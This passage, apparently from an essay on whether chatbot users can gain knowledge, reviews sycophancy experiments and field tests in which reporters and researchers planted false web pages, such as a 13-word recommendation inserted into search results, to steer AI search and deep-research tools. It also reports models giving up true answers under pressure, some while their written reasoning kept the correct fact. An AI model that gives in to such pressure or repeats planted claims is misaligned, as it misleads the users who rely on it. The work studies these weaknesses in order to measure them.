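Planted content works differently, because the reader doesn't know whether it is there. Let *q* be the probability that the model reads planted content supporting the claim, and suppose such content makes it assert the claim 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The model then asserts a true claim with probability 0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.9*q*, and a false one with probability 0.05(1 − *q*) + 0.9*q*. Raising *q* from zero to 30% hardly changes how often the model asserts true claims, since it would mostly have asserted them anyway, but makes it about six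 times as likely to assert a false one.

A 1% risk that strangers have planted content lowers the reader's probability only from 0.95 to 0.94, so their ability to plant it barely matters if they rarely do. A risk of about 6.5% is enough to matter, because it lowers the probability to 0.90.

The same figures show how a defeater works. Suppose the reader thinks the risk of planted content is 1%, then learns from a good newspaper that it is 30% for questions like hers. Her probability should fall from 0.94 to 0.75, although she has learned nothing about the claim itself. If she finds out that the model definitely read a planted page, and knows nothing else about how it reached its answer, her probability should return to 0.5. But if the risk is 30% and she never hears about it, she will remain 94% confident in claims of which only 75% are true.

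It also matters which way the planted content pushes. The invented history in Leila's case gave 1882, and she read 1890. Suppose there was a 30% chance that such a page would affect the answer, and that whenever it did, the model said 1890 only 10% of the time, whatever the truth. If we treat 1890 and 1882 as the only possible answers and start from even odds, her answer of 1890 still makes that date 91% likely. Readers should worry most about steering towards the answer they received. (This is also why a hotel's glowing review from a chatbot deserves more suspicion than a lukewarm one, if the hotel's owner is the person most likely to have planted something.)

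The original argument succeeds only if the likelihood ratio is 1, or close to it, whenever steering is possible. In these examples, the ratio falls to 1 only if planted content is certainly present and completely overrides the facts. A defender could reply that readers don't know the real figures. That is a serious difficulty, but it is a reason to find out how often steering happens and to be less confident in the meantime.

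### The encyclopedia that anyone can edit

Wikipedia is a good test of whether people can learn from a source that anyone can steer. Any reader can change most of its articles, and the change appears to everyone. In its early years, many critics thought this made it worthless. A former editor of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* compared its readers to visitors to a public lavatory, who can't know who used it before them.

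Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, takes seriously the worries that contributors may be ignorant and that some set out to deceive. Somebody edited the entry on the journalist John Seigenthaler to claim that he had been involved in the Kennedy assassinations, and the claim stayed there for more than four months. The comedian Stephen Colbert urged his television audience to edit the entry on African elephants to state that the population had tripled in six months, which Fallis counts as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

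Even so, Fallis concludes that people are likely to gain knowledge from Wikipedia. In a comparison of science entries, the journal *Nature* found it only slightly less reliable than *Britannica*. Other researchers inserted plausible errors and found that editors usually corrected vandalism within minutes. Results in other fields were more mixed. Magnus compared philosophy entries in 2006 and found that Wikipedia's varied widely in quality and contained more major errors than *Britannica*'s, but far fewer minor ones.

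These studies are old, but they show that a source anyone can steer can still be fairly reliable. Fallis suggests that it is fairer to compare Wikipedia with what people would otherwise have used, usually whatever website a search engine finds. The same is true of chatbots, since someone who stops using one may go back to a page that nobody checks.

Wikipedia works partly because a reader who finds an error can easily fix it. Fallis admits that this can't be the whole explanation, since errors are just as easy to add. But readers can also see an article's full history, the discussions in which editors argued about it, and what else its contributors have written. A tool called WikiScanner traced anonymous edits to the organisations whose computers had made them, so readers could see whether a company's employees had edited the article about it.

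A chatbot's answers have none of these protections. Daniel's false answer existed only in his conversation, where no other reader could see or correct it. If Leila had read 1882 and told nobody, she would never have discovered that Ruth had read 1890. Readers also can't edit the stranger's page of invented history. Ruth could complain to the chatbot's developer, which might stop it from giving that answer. But Magnus points out that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious bad answer, users can't tell whether it has improved in general or its developer has patched only that mistake.

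Privacy also limits the damage users can do. Every Wikipedia reader could see the false claim about Seigenthaler for months, while Daniel misled only himself. So Wikipedia is more exposed than a chatbot to mischief by its users, but better at detecting and repairing the results.

It is also easier to say who stands behind a Wikipedia article than who stands behind a chatbot's answer. In *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony*, Tollefsen (2009) asks whether Wikipedia's entries are the testimony of individual contributors or of Wikipedia itself. She had argued earlier that a group can sometimes testify in its own right, and that reductionists can explain how people are justified in believing it. Fallis adds that we trust an encyclopedia because we trust the process that produces its entries, and seldom because we know anything about the author. An article that many editors have read and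 left alone has been through such a process. No group of people has read or agreed to the sentence a chatbot has just written for Daniel.

Someone could use this contrast to improve the original argument, by saying that nobody is entitled to trust a source that others can steer *without anyone being able to notice*. Wikipedia mostly passes this test, and chatbots seem to fail it. But the test is still too strict. People learned from printed encyclopedias because the editors kept most errors out, even though readers couldn't see the drafts or the editors' disagreements. Fallis describes traditional encyclopedias as less open than Wikipedia for this reason. A trustworthy source needs some process that keeps false answers rare, and being open to inspection is only one way to achieve that. A chatbot's developer can test it and filter out bad pages, though readers usually have to take the developer's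 word for how well this works.

### Answers chosen for one person

Search engines gave different people different answers before chatbots did. Miller and Record describe an experiment by the writer Eli Pariser, who asked two friends to search Google for "BP" in the spring of 2010, while oil from one of the company's wells was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. The women were similar in education, politics and where they lived. One saw news, with links about the spill on the first page. The other saw information for investors, and the only mention of the spill on her first page was in an advertisement from BP.

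The example involves only two friends, and Miller and Record accept that how far such filtering harms people's beliefs is partly an empirical question. Their main concern is that users can't find out how far it harms their own. They also think the usual theories of justification have trouble with this case. If justification depends only on a person's evidence, someone could be highly justified because a filter had shown her only evidence for one side. If it depends on the reliability of her mental processes, two people with equally reliable minds could type the same words into the same search engine and end up with beliefs of different quality. A reliabilist could count the search engine as part of the process, but would then have to explain where the person ends and the machine begins.

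Miller and Record propose that a belief is justified only if the person formed it responsibly, by doing what she reasonably could to make sure that her information was not biased or incomplete. What she can reasonably do depends on the technology available. Sprint judges once decided close races by eye, but after photo-finish cameras arrived, they were expected to use them. Miller and Record describe three ways in which someone can fail to have a justified belief:

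- She didn't make enquiries that she ought to have made.
- She made them, and the evidence didn't support the claim.
- The claim needs a kind of check that nobody can yet carry out.

A chatbot user can fall into the last of these when she needs to know whether an answer is one-sided and can't see the hidden instructions or how the pages were ranked. But she can often open a newspaper or a reference book instead. Because this is easy, Miller and Record think that she is usually responsible for doing so, and that not knowing about the filtering is usually no excuse.

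This would be too strict as a rule for every question. Ruth doesn't seem irresponsible for believing a chatbot's answer about a bridge without going to the library. Miller and Record allow that people can acquire justification through a filter when the subject doesn't call for close monitoring. A personalised system may well give two users different impressions of an oil company, but there is no obvious reason it would give them different opening dates for the same bridge.

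The advice to look elsewhere also assumes that the second source is independent of the first. De Villiers-Botha, in *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*, observes that people who follow the usual advice to check what they read on social media will very probably use Google. If the search engine has also adjusted its results to suit them, the check may be weaker than it looks. Fallis noticed a similar problem with Wikipedia, because many websites copied its articles and so seemed to confirm them. He thought readers could easily recognise a word-for-word copy. It would be much harder to tell that two chatbots had paraphrased the same planted page.

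A chatbot also hides more than a search engine does. Pariser's friends could at least see a list of websites and choose between them, while a chatbot may combine several pages into one sentence. Clark and colleagues point out that when an answer has no citations, users have to rely on the model alone and will probably accept what it says unless they know of a defeater. Non-reductionists think that people may treat human speakers in this way. But the rule protects a hearer only if she tends to encounter defeaters, and someone who sees only her own personalised answer is unlikely to. Users also have to decide whether a chatbot is the right tool for their question. Clark and colleagues argue that providers could safely take over this responsibility, for example by sending people to a better source when the chatbot is unsuitable.

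### No single figure for reliability

We could answer much of this if we knew how reliable chatbots were, but Magnus thinks no single figure could measure their reliability. One chatbot's record shows nothing about another's, and a company may change its chatbot between visits. Accuracy also varies with the subject and with small differences in the prompt. So even if somebody reported that a chatbot's statements were true 90% of the time, a user couldn't assume that the next one she read had a 90% chance of being true.

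People who don't know how reliable a source is can often test it on things they already know. If a guidebook is right about your own town, you have some reason to believe it about the next one. Magnus explains that this works because it would be a coincidence if the guidebook's reliability ran out exactly where your knowledge did. (He calls the method calibration, which has nothing to do with whether a model's confidence matches its success rate.)

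Magnus uses an example from his own field to show how it can fail. The name "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis" appears in only a handful of papers. When he asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly, it said that it had no information. But when he first asked about the argument from inductive risk, a well-known related topic, and then asked how the two were connected, it produced several paragraphs that were often terrible. In one exchange it said that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although Popper and Lewis aren't in the name. Its account of inductive risk could be quite good, so a user who knew that subject would have been encouraged by the answer, even though asking about inductive risk first led ChatGPT to make up an account of the thesis.

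Here the user steered the system without any pressure or bad intention, by making a sensible check that changed what came next. This can't happen with a guidebook, because reading the page on one town carefully doesn't change the page on the next.

Magnus finds problems with other familiar methods too. A fluent, expert style is normally a sign that a writer knows the subject, but a chatbot can write in that style about anything. Readers can still reject an obviously absurd claim, but sounding plausible is not enough reason to accept one. Asking the same chatbot to confirm its answer adds little. In 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. It replied that it had checked the legal databases, which it could not do, and a judge later fined him.

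Magnus's examples come from early versions of ChatGPT, and newer chatbots can often search for a source before they answer. His argument about a single figure for reliability doesn't depend on those examples, and it seems right. But we don't need a single figure for people either. A doctor can be reliable about hearts when no patient is pressing a diagnosis on her, even if she is poor on skin. The table similarly gives a chatbot one likelihood ratio for a plain question and another for a leading one.

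Magnus could reply that this helps only if users can tell which kind of case they are in. They partly can, since Ruth knows whether she has started a new conversation and asked a plain question about something well documented. She can't know in the same way whether a stranger has planted a page or an operator has added an instruction, so she needs evidence from people who have studied how often this happens.

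Any published figure also needs a date, the model's name and a description of how the testers asked their questions. A score from plain questions in the spring may not predict well how an updated model will respond to a long argument in the autumn. Users like Daniel, who argue, need to know how often a particular model abandons a true answer under pressure, which experimenters can measure directly.

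## Controlled experiments: can a user talk a model out of the truth?

The simplest way to measure how often a model gives up a true answer is to ask it a question, object to its answer without giving a reason, and see whether it changes its answer. In other versions, the user hints at a wrong answer in the question itself, or keeps arguing for many turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Researchers have run these tests since at least 2023, and the results depend heavily on how the user objects and for how long.

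### The early tests

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. When the user merely expressed doubt, the models often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

Users could also mislead the models without objecting to anything. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer in their question, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. In another test, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The models often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the real author when asked.

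SycEval, a 2025 study from Stanford University, found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were sycophantic in 58% of cases. United Nations University's *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models* reports that the model switched from a wrong answer to a right one after the user objected in 43.5% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. So about three-quarters of the cases counted as sycophancy left the user with a better answer. Objections that cited a source were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

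SycEval also found that models gave way more often when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that in the milder forms of these objections, only the early one named an alternative answer. When they added a late objection that also named one, naming an answer made models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to follow the user, and the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. They tested small open models, which anyone can download. If the result holds for larger models, Daniel made the model more likely to follow him by insisting on 1882 instead of just saying that 1890 looked wrong.

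Sharma and colleagues thought human ratings were partly to blame. In 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, though people also tended to prefer truthful responses. Many later papers repeated this explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested it on three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The copies trained only on ordinary text and example conversations were already, on average, about as sycophantic as the finished models. Training on human preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) adds that raters' preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Large commercial models may be different,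 but developers probably can't fix sycophancy by changing the ratings alone.

### Twenty turns against the shape of the Earth

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Anna Sokol, Marianna Ganapini and Nitesh Chawla tried to talk models out of much firmer truths, arguing that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. Accepting any of these claims would force a person to revise many other beliefs, though fewer in the case of Spain's capital. People tend to protect a belief that many others depend on, even when they can't answer an argument against it. The experiment tested whether models do the same.

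The questioners used four kinds of pressure, none of which included any evidence about the Earth, the Moon or the other subjects:

- *Epistemic* pressure used sceptical arguments that the model has no real knowledge, only patterns from its training text.
- *Relational* pressure appealed to friendship and trust.
- *Concession exploitation* turned the model's earlier admissions against it.
- *Meta-argumentative* pressure criticised how the model was arguing and ignored what it said.

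The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model had five fresh conversations about each claim.

All eight earlier models gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough to move each of them. After accepting that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described ships fading into the haze and the sun circling overhead like a lamp. The later models lasted longer. Some rejected the appeals to friendship, pointed out the contradictions the user was setting up, or stopped cooperating when the only alternative was to accept the falsehood, but none held out throughout. The most resistant models first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training, then applied this to the particular fact, and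 finally gave up the fact.

The criteria made it easy for a model to fail. A model counted as giving way if it did so in even one of its five conversations, and Sokol and colleagues don't report how often each model gave way. Suspending judgement also counted, though saying that the Moon landing is uncertain is a less serious failure than saying it was fake.

The paper also describes its procedure inconsistently. According to the caption of its main results, every model went through the same 20 turns whatever it replied, but according to the methods section, the questioners adapted to the replies and stopped once the model gave way. If the questioners adapted, the number of turns a model lasted depends partly on how well they argued.

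No humans took the test, but a philosophy student who had just spent an hour on Descartes might well say she can't be certain the Earth is round, while still expecting to change her watch when she flew to Tokyo. People can also admit that they can't answer an argument and still reject its conclusion, which no model kept doing to the end. Hardly anyone can explain what is wrong with Zeno's proof that Achilles never catches the tortoise, but people still believe that he would. The models mostly held their position while they had a reply and gave it up when they ran out. That is a weakness in an informant, because clever arguments for false conclusions aren't hard to find.

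### Ninety philosophical questions

Sokol and colleagues' results show that models can give way to such arguments, but not how often. Au and Noronha (2026) measured this in *Beyond Social Pressure* with PPT-Bench, a set of 90 questions. Each question first states a position and asks whether the model agrees. It then presents an argument against the position from a philosophical tradition, and a longer version adds a second argument over four turns. The four types of argument attack the possibility of knowledge, the basis of values, the authority of the model's reasoning, and the idea that the model has a lasting self whose earlier statements could bind it.

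After a single argument, models weakened or abandoned between 23.3% of their positions (Nemotron 3 Super 120B) and 86.7% (Ministral 8B, the smallest model tested). Most of these changes were partial. Complete reversals ranged from 1.1% to 12.2%.

Even the partial changes are hard to interpret, because a model that keeps its position but adds a qualification can count as having moved. GPT-4o, which did the scoring, agreed with a human about whether a model had moved in 78% of cases. Two humans agreed in only 70%, so the disagreement seems to come more from the difficulty of the task than from GPT-4o. Only 20 of the 90 questions are factual, and the others concern ethics, safety, social norms and the model itself. If someone asks a chatbot whether it has stable values and then gives it a good argument that it doesn't, the chatbot may be right to change its answer. The 86.7% figure therefore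 doesn't measure how often users can talk Ministral out of the truth.

Au and Noronha continued the argument with four of the models. Nemotron had moved least after one argument, but in 32% of cases the second argument pushed it further from its original position. Mistral Small had moved much more at first, but returned towards its original position in 51% of cases. A test with a single objection can therefore misrank models on how they behave in a long conversation.

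### Results from late 2026

Two tests from the autumn of 2026 cover more recent models. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who is persistent, confident and wrong. The conversations began with questions that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road (the sensors detect metal). The simulated user then argued for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. The criterion for failure was stricter than in the two studies above, since a model failed only if it asserted the falsehood in its own voice as a general truth, or had not given the correct fact in its first answer.

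The table shows the results for 100 such questions. The last two columns include the failures in the first.

| Model | No correction in first answer | Failed by turn 5 | Failed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which may have affected its own score, though a human checker agreed with 88% of its verdicts. All four models were harder to persuade when the user argued for a stereotype. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but have no equivalent training to make them stick to ordinary facts.

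Emotional appeals worked best. The model's position weakened in 44% of the turns that used one, compared with 20% for bad logical arguments and 22% for plain disagreement. Adapting to the model's replies also helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on 50% of the questions within five turns when the user adapted, compared with 20% when the user followed a fixed script.

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Tang and colleagues examined this reasoning at the point where the model gave in to the user. It still contained the correct fact in half of the cases they could examine for Claude Sonnet 5, and in 83% for Gemini and DeepSeek. In one conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply did not include one.

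This bears on whether a chatbot like Daniel's still had some internal state that represented 1890 when it apologised to him. It suggests that models often keep the right answer available while giving the wrong one. A functionalist could take that as evidence of insincerity. Pritchard could reply that the written reasoning is just more output, and no better proof of belief than the answer. Either way, these models already had the fact they needed, so more knowledge wouldn't have helped them.

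*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that support many roofs and bridges. In the sycophancy test, a student gave the model a correct solution but insisted that it was wrong, claiming that friends, a professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. Gemini 4 Argon still confirmed the correct work in 98.5% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, did so in only 46.5%.

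Some of those failures may have happened because the model couldn't solve the problem. On the problems that each model had solved correctly by itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct solution 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%.

If the student was honest, the professor and the answer key were evidence, and a good tutor would have rechecked the work and found that it was right. A model may defend its calculations better than its facts, because it can rework a truss problem from the beginning but can't work out the opening date of a bridge. The student also sent only one message. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks far worse after 25 turns in SPINE than after one message here, and nobody has shown that Gemini 4 Argon would keep its near-perfect record against someone who kept arguing.

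Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask the models neutrally about correct work, so some of the rejections may have been ordinary mistakes. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a better control, which replays the same conversation without the objection and asks for the answer again. Changes that also appear in this version can't be due to the objection.

### Insistence and evidence

A model that started with the right answers and never changed them would do very well on these tests, but it would also ignore good evidence. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy, so that justified changes of mind don't count. The user has to express a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the model has to move towards it, and the move has to reduce accuracy, weaken independent reasoning or deprive the user of a correction they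 should have had. To judge the third condition, the paper suggests asking whether a knowledgeable, honest adviser would have said something materially different.

Even an objection with no evidence can be useful if it makes the model check its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and expressed doubt about every answer. When Qwen3-4B could reply at length, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.7%. When Lee limited it to a few sentences, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell slightly. Tests that force short replies can therefore make doubt look more harmful than it is.

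Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the objection, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

so expressing doubt helps only if *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*). A very accurate model has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. If a model that was right 97% of the time had Qwen3-4B's rates of correcting and abandoning answers, doubting everything it said would lower its accuracy by about 12 percentage points. To gain from the doubt, it would have to abandon fewer than about 1.3% of its right answers.

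A user can also judge how likely an answer is to be right by whether the model sticks to it when doubted. On Lee's figures, Qwen3-4B's answer has a 66% chance of being right before the user expresses doubt, and at least about 75% if the model then keeps it. If the model changes its answer, the new one is right at most 62% of the time.

Qwen3-4B gave up false answers at least three times as readily as true ones. If models were as indifferent to the truth as Pritchard thinks, it should have given up both equally readily. It may have dropped the answers it was least sure of, but then its confidence must have been somewhat related to whether the answers were true, or it would have given up true answers just as readily.

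Models do worse when the user argues for a particular wrong answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models in two ways. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one. If its first answer was wrong, the user supplied a passage supporting the right one. On average, the models gave up between 17% and 74% of their right answers under pressure, and corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones when shown the passage. One of them, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, was more likely to abandon a right answer when the user disagreed than to correct a wrong one when shown evidence.

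Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, which often made them worse at learning from evidence. After training on a set of fact-checking questions, one Llama model abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to learn from evidence worked better but still failed in some cases. This is a good reason to distrust any claim to have fixed sycophancy that reports only how often a model kept its answer under pressure.

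It is also hard to say what should count as evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a test that scores models for both sycophancy and stubbornness. A model counts as stubborn if it keeps its original answer after receiving a passage that contradicts that answer. But the researchers made up the passages, so a model that had the right answer and kept it would count as stubborn. Testing whether a model uses the text it receives can still be useful, for example if a company wants a chatbot to follow its latest price list. But if a stranger had planted the passage, it would be better to trust the model that kept its answer.

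A good informant has to consider both a passage's content and how likely it is to be accurate. Ma and colleagues found that the same passage corrected fewer errors when the user presented it as their own opinion than when it appeared as a reference note. This difference seems sensible, since reference works are usually more reliable than people in an argument, but anyone can label a passage a reference note.

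Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested both kinds of behaviour in more natural conversations, with five messages from the user and five replies. In one of their examples, a manager suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should keep saying that there is no proof if the manager only asks it to take his side, but should change its mind if he produces a message in which the colleague admits it. Under sustained pressure, the eight models they tested either gave in or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. (The researchers made two versions of each scenario and preferred one that another model had failed, so the scenarios are harder than a random sample of conversations would be.)

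A model can also keep to the truth without making it clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often surround a correction with so much agreement that the correction is hard to find. Such a reply would pass a test that only checks whether the right fact appears somewhere in it.

### The user who asks without pressing

Ruth asked one plain question, so the rates at which models give way under pressure are very little help in judging how likely the answer she got was to be wrong. In SPINE, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 97% of the questions by the 25th turn, but on only 6% in its first answer, even though the questions were misleading. Among the models tested on engineering problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions when the student objected. GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed a similar share, 76%, but solved only 64.5% of the problems. Someone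 who just wanted a truss problem solved would do much better with Sol, but couldn't tell that from the results under pressure.

These results also don't show that Ruth's belief was unsafe, since she never came close to spending 20 turns denying that machines can know anything. Daniel's case is different because he did argue. The models in SPINE failed on between a quarter and a half of the questions within five turns, which allow for at most four objections. This is only a rough guide to what would happen to someone like Daniel, because simulated users may be more skilful or more stubborn than real ones.

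The most worrying results for ordinary users are those in which nobody argued. Sharma and colleagues lowered models' accuracy just by having the user mention a wrong answer, which people do all the time. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of 1.2 million medical trials, treats this as a separate problem from giving way later. In some of its trials, the false claim is in the user's first question, and in others the user raises it only after the model has answered correctly. A patient who asks how many days of antibiotics will clear up her flu is in the first situation. Antibiotics don't work against flu, so a model that answered "seven" would fail her even if it could withstand 25 turns of argument.

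## Field tests and incidents: steering by outsiders and by developers

Leila asked a plain question and never argued, but a stranger's page still nearly led the AI to give her the wrong year for the Forth Bridge. Reporters and researchers have planted false pages to see what AI tools would do with them. A developer's influence is harder to test from outside, so most of what the public knows about it comes from visible failures.

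### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* describes how he put himself first, with seven and a half at a fictional event, the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's ordinary search results) were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude didn't, though it may just have been slower to find the page.

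Hardly anyone had searched for the subject before, so Germain's page had no competition. According to Germain, the AI tools presented his claim as fact, whereas a librarian who found only that page might have said that the one source was the winner's own website.

In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried the same trick with an article that named her the champion, but the AI tool still named him. By then his claim appeared in several places, including his BBC article, which explained that it was false. He thinks the tool kept naming him because of those extra pages, which would mean that reporting on a falsehood can help to spread it.

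Gizmodo later found that Google and ChatGPT had stopped presenting Germain as a real champion. They may still have been just as easy to fool in general, since, as Magnus warned, a company can patch one notorious answer without fixing the rest. Germain had also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

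Companies have more serious reasons to do this. Germain found AI answers containing the false claim that a brand of cannabis gummies had no side effects, and answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey drawn from the clinics' own publicity.

### A restaurant that doesn't exist

Germain's test used one page and a handful of tools. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran a much larger experiment on "deep-research" systems, which split a question into many web searches and write a report with sources. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three such systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Their software added text to the search results before the systems read them, without planting anything on the real web.

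They first ran the questions without any planted text. User-written sites, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, supplied 16.7% of the addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. The systems also retrieved some pages repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. A system that runs dozens of searches can therefore seem to draw on many sources when it has mostly found the same few pages.

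For each topic, the researchers then took the search extract from one such page and added about 13 words recommending something fictional. In one example, they praised Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. It appeared in Co-STORM's report as "highly recommended", alongside real restaurants.

The systems retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs. When they did, 38% to 51% of the reports named the fictional product or business. Across all reports, whether or not the system retrieved the page, 22% to 37% named it. This overall range is closer to the risk for someone asking about a topic where somebody has planted text, because she can't know whether the search will find it.

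Results varied a lot by topic. Among reports that had retrieved the altered page, between 45% and 100% recommended a fictional roadside assistance service, depending on the system, but no more than 30% recommended a fictional cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more cautious about recommending an unknown cryptocurrency. No system retrieved the planted text when asked about weight-loss supplements, probably because the searches mostly found health authorities and similar sites.

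Other supplements were riskier. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of an online forum about supplements noticed people planting text there and tightened their rules. In response, the researchers tested 460 questions about substances with little good evidence behind them. Co-STORM read the planted text for about a fifth of the questions, and 10% of all its reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

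The systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports, and a stronger model might be harder to fool. The researchers couldn't test commercial systems without putting false text on the live web, but they counted the sources those systems cited. User-written sites made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. Two products that look similar to a customer may therefore differ greatly in how exposed they are to false text on such sites.

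A reader would have little chance of noticing the planted recommendation. Each altered report resembled the unaltered report on the same question more closely than unaltered reports on related questions resembled one another. The planted text usually added one item and left the rest of the report mostly unchanged, so someone who read about Sol Azteca could still have learned about the real restaurants on the list. If she then discovered that Sol Azteca didn't exist, she would have some reason to doubt the other recommendations too, even though they were accurate.

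### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

In April 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in China posted articles on three topics on the live web and asked ten AI search tools about them every day for a week (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). The first topic was an invented concept, which Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* identifies as the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". The second was a real question of opinion, whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. The third was a keyboard that doesn't exist. Each article contained invented names or numbers that the researchers could recognise in the tools' answers.

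The table counts answers only from the day a tool first cited one of the articles and leaves out tools that never did. It therefore shows what happened once a tool had found the articles.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Question of opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
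| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

All four of the tools that mainly serve English speakers cited the invented concept. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so in 94% of its answers, Google's tool in 45%, Perplexity in 37% and ChatGPT in 35%. The invented details turned up less often. Grok repeated one in 53% of its answers, ChatGPT in 10% and Google's tool in 6%, while Perplexity never did. An answer can repeat a detail while casting doubt on it, so these figures don't show how often the tools presented the details as true. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers would have convinced anyone.

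The other two topics did much worse, and among the English-language tools only Perplexity cited an article on either. But a follow-up with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and products, suggests that the first topic was not a fluke. Nine of the ten drew at least one citation or invented detail, and 28.8% of all the answers repeated a detail.

Where the articles appeared also mattered. When the researchers published matching articles about little-known places, the tools always picked up the article on a often-cited site before the others. On one rarely cited site, it took 20 articles to get any response, and 40 articles on a self-hosted website got none within a week. This seems to conflict with Germain's success on his own website. His site already existed and belonged to a working journalist, but the studies also differ in their questions and dates, so it isn't clear why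 the results differed.

The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a scientific technique they had made up. Within an hour of the firm's posts, the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented terms. This was a single purchase, so it shows only that such a service can work.

After the researchers deleted their articles on the eleventh day, some tools went on citing them until the study ended four days later. *Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM*, published on the French programming site Developpez, retells a marketer's account of his or her own experiment. The marketer filled a website with invented statistics in March 2026. Google removed almost all of the site from its search results within a month, but ChatGPT and other chatbots reportedly kept citing it for seven months. Banks, large companies and academic researchers also linked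 to it. Someone checking a chatbot's figure might have found it on a bank's website and taken that as independent confirmation.

Two other tests used invented brands. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports that a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend a made-up deodorant over real ones. The software company Ahrefs invented a maker of luxury paperweights and published conflicting stories about it, along with an official page that denied them. PPC Land reports that almost all of the eight AI tools used the false stories. Ahrefs had also made up the official page, and the tools had no way to determine which of its inventions were supposed to be true, yet the company presented the result as AI choosing lies over the truth. With an established company, a tool could at least compare the stories with years of independent reporting.

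### Google's new wording

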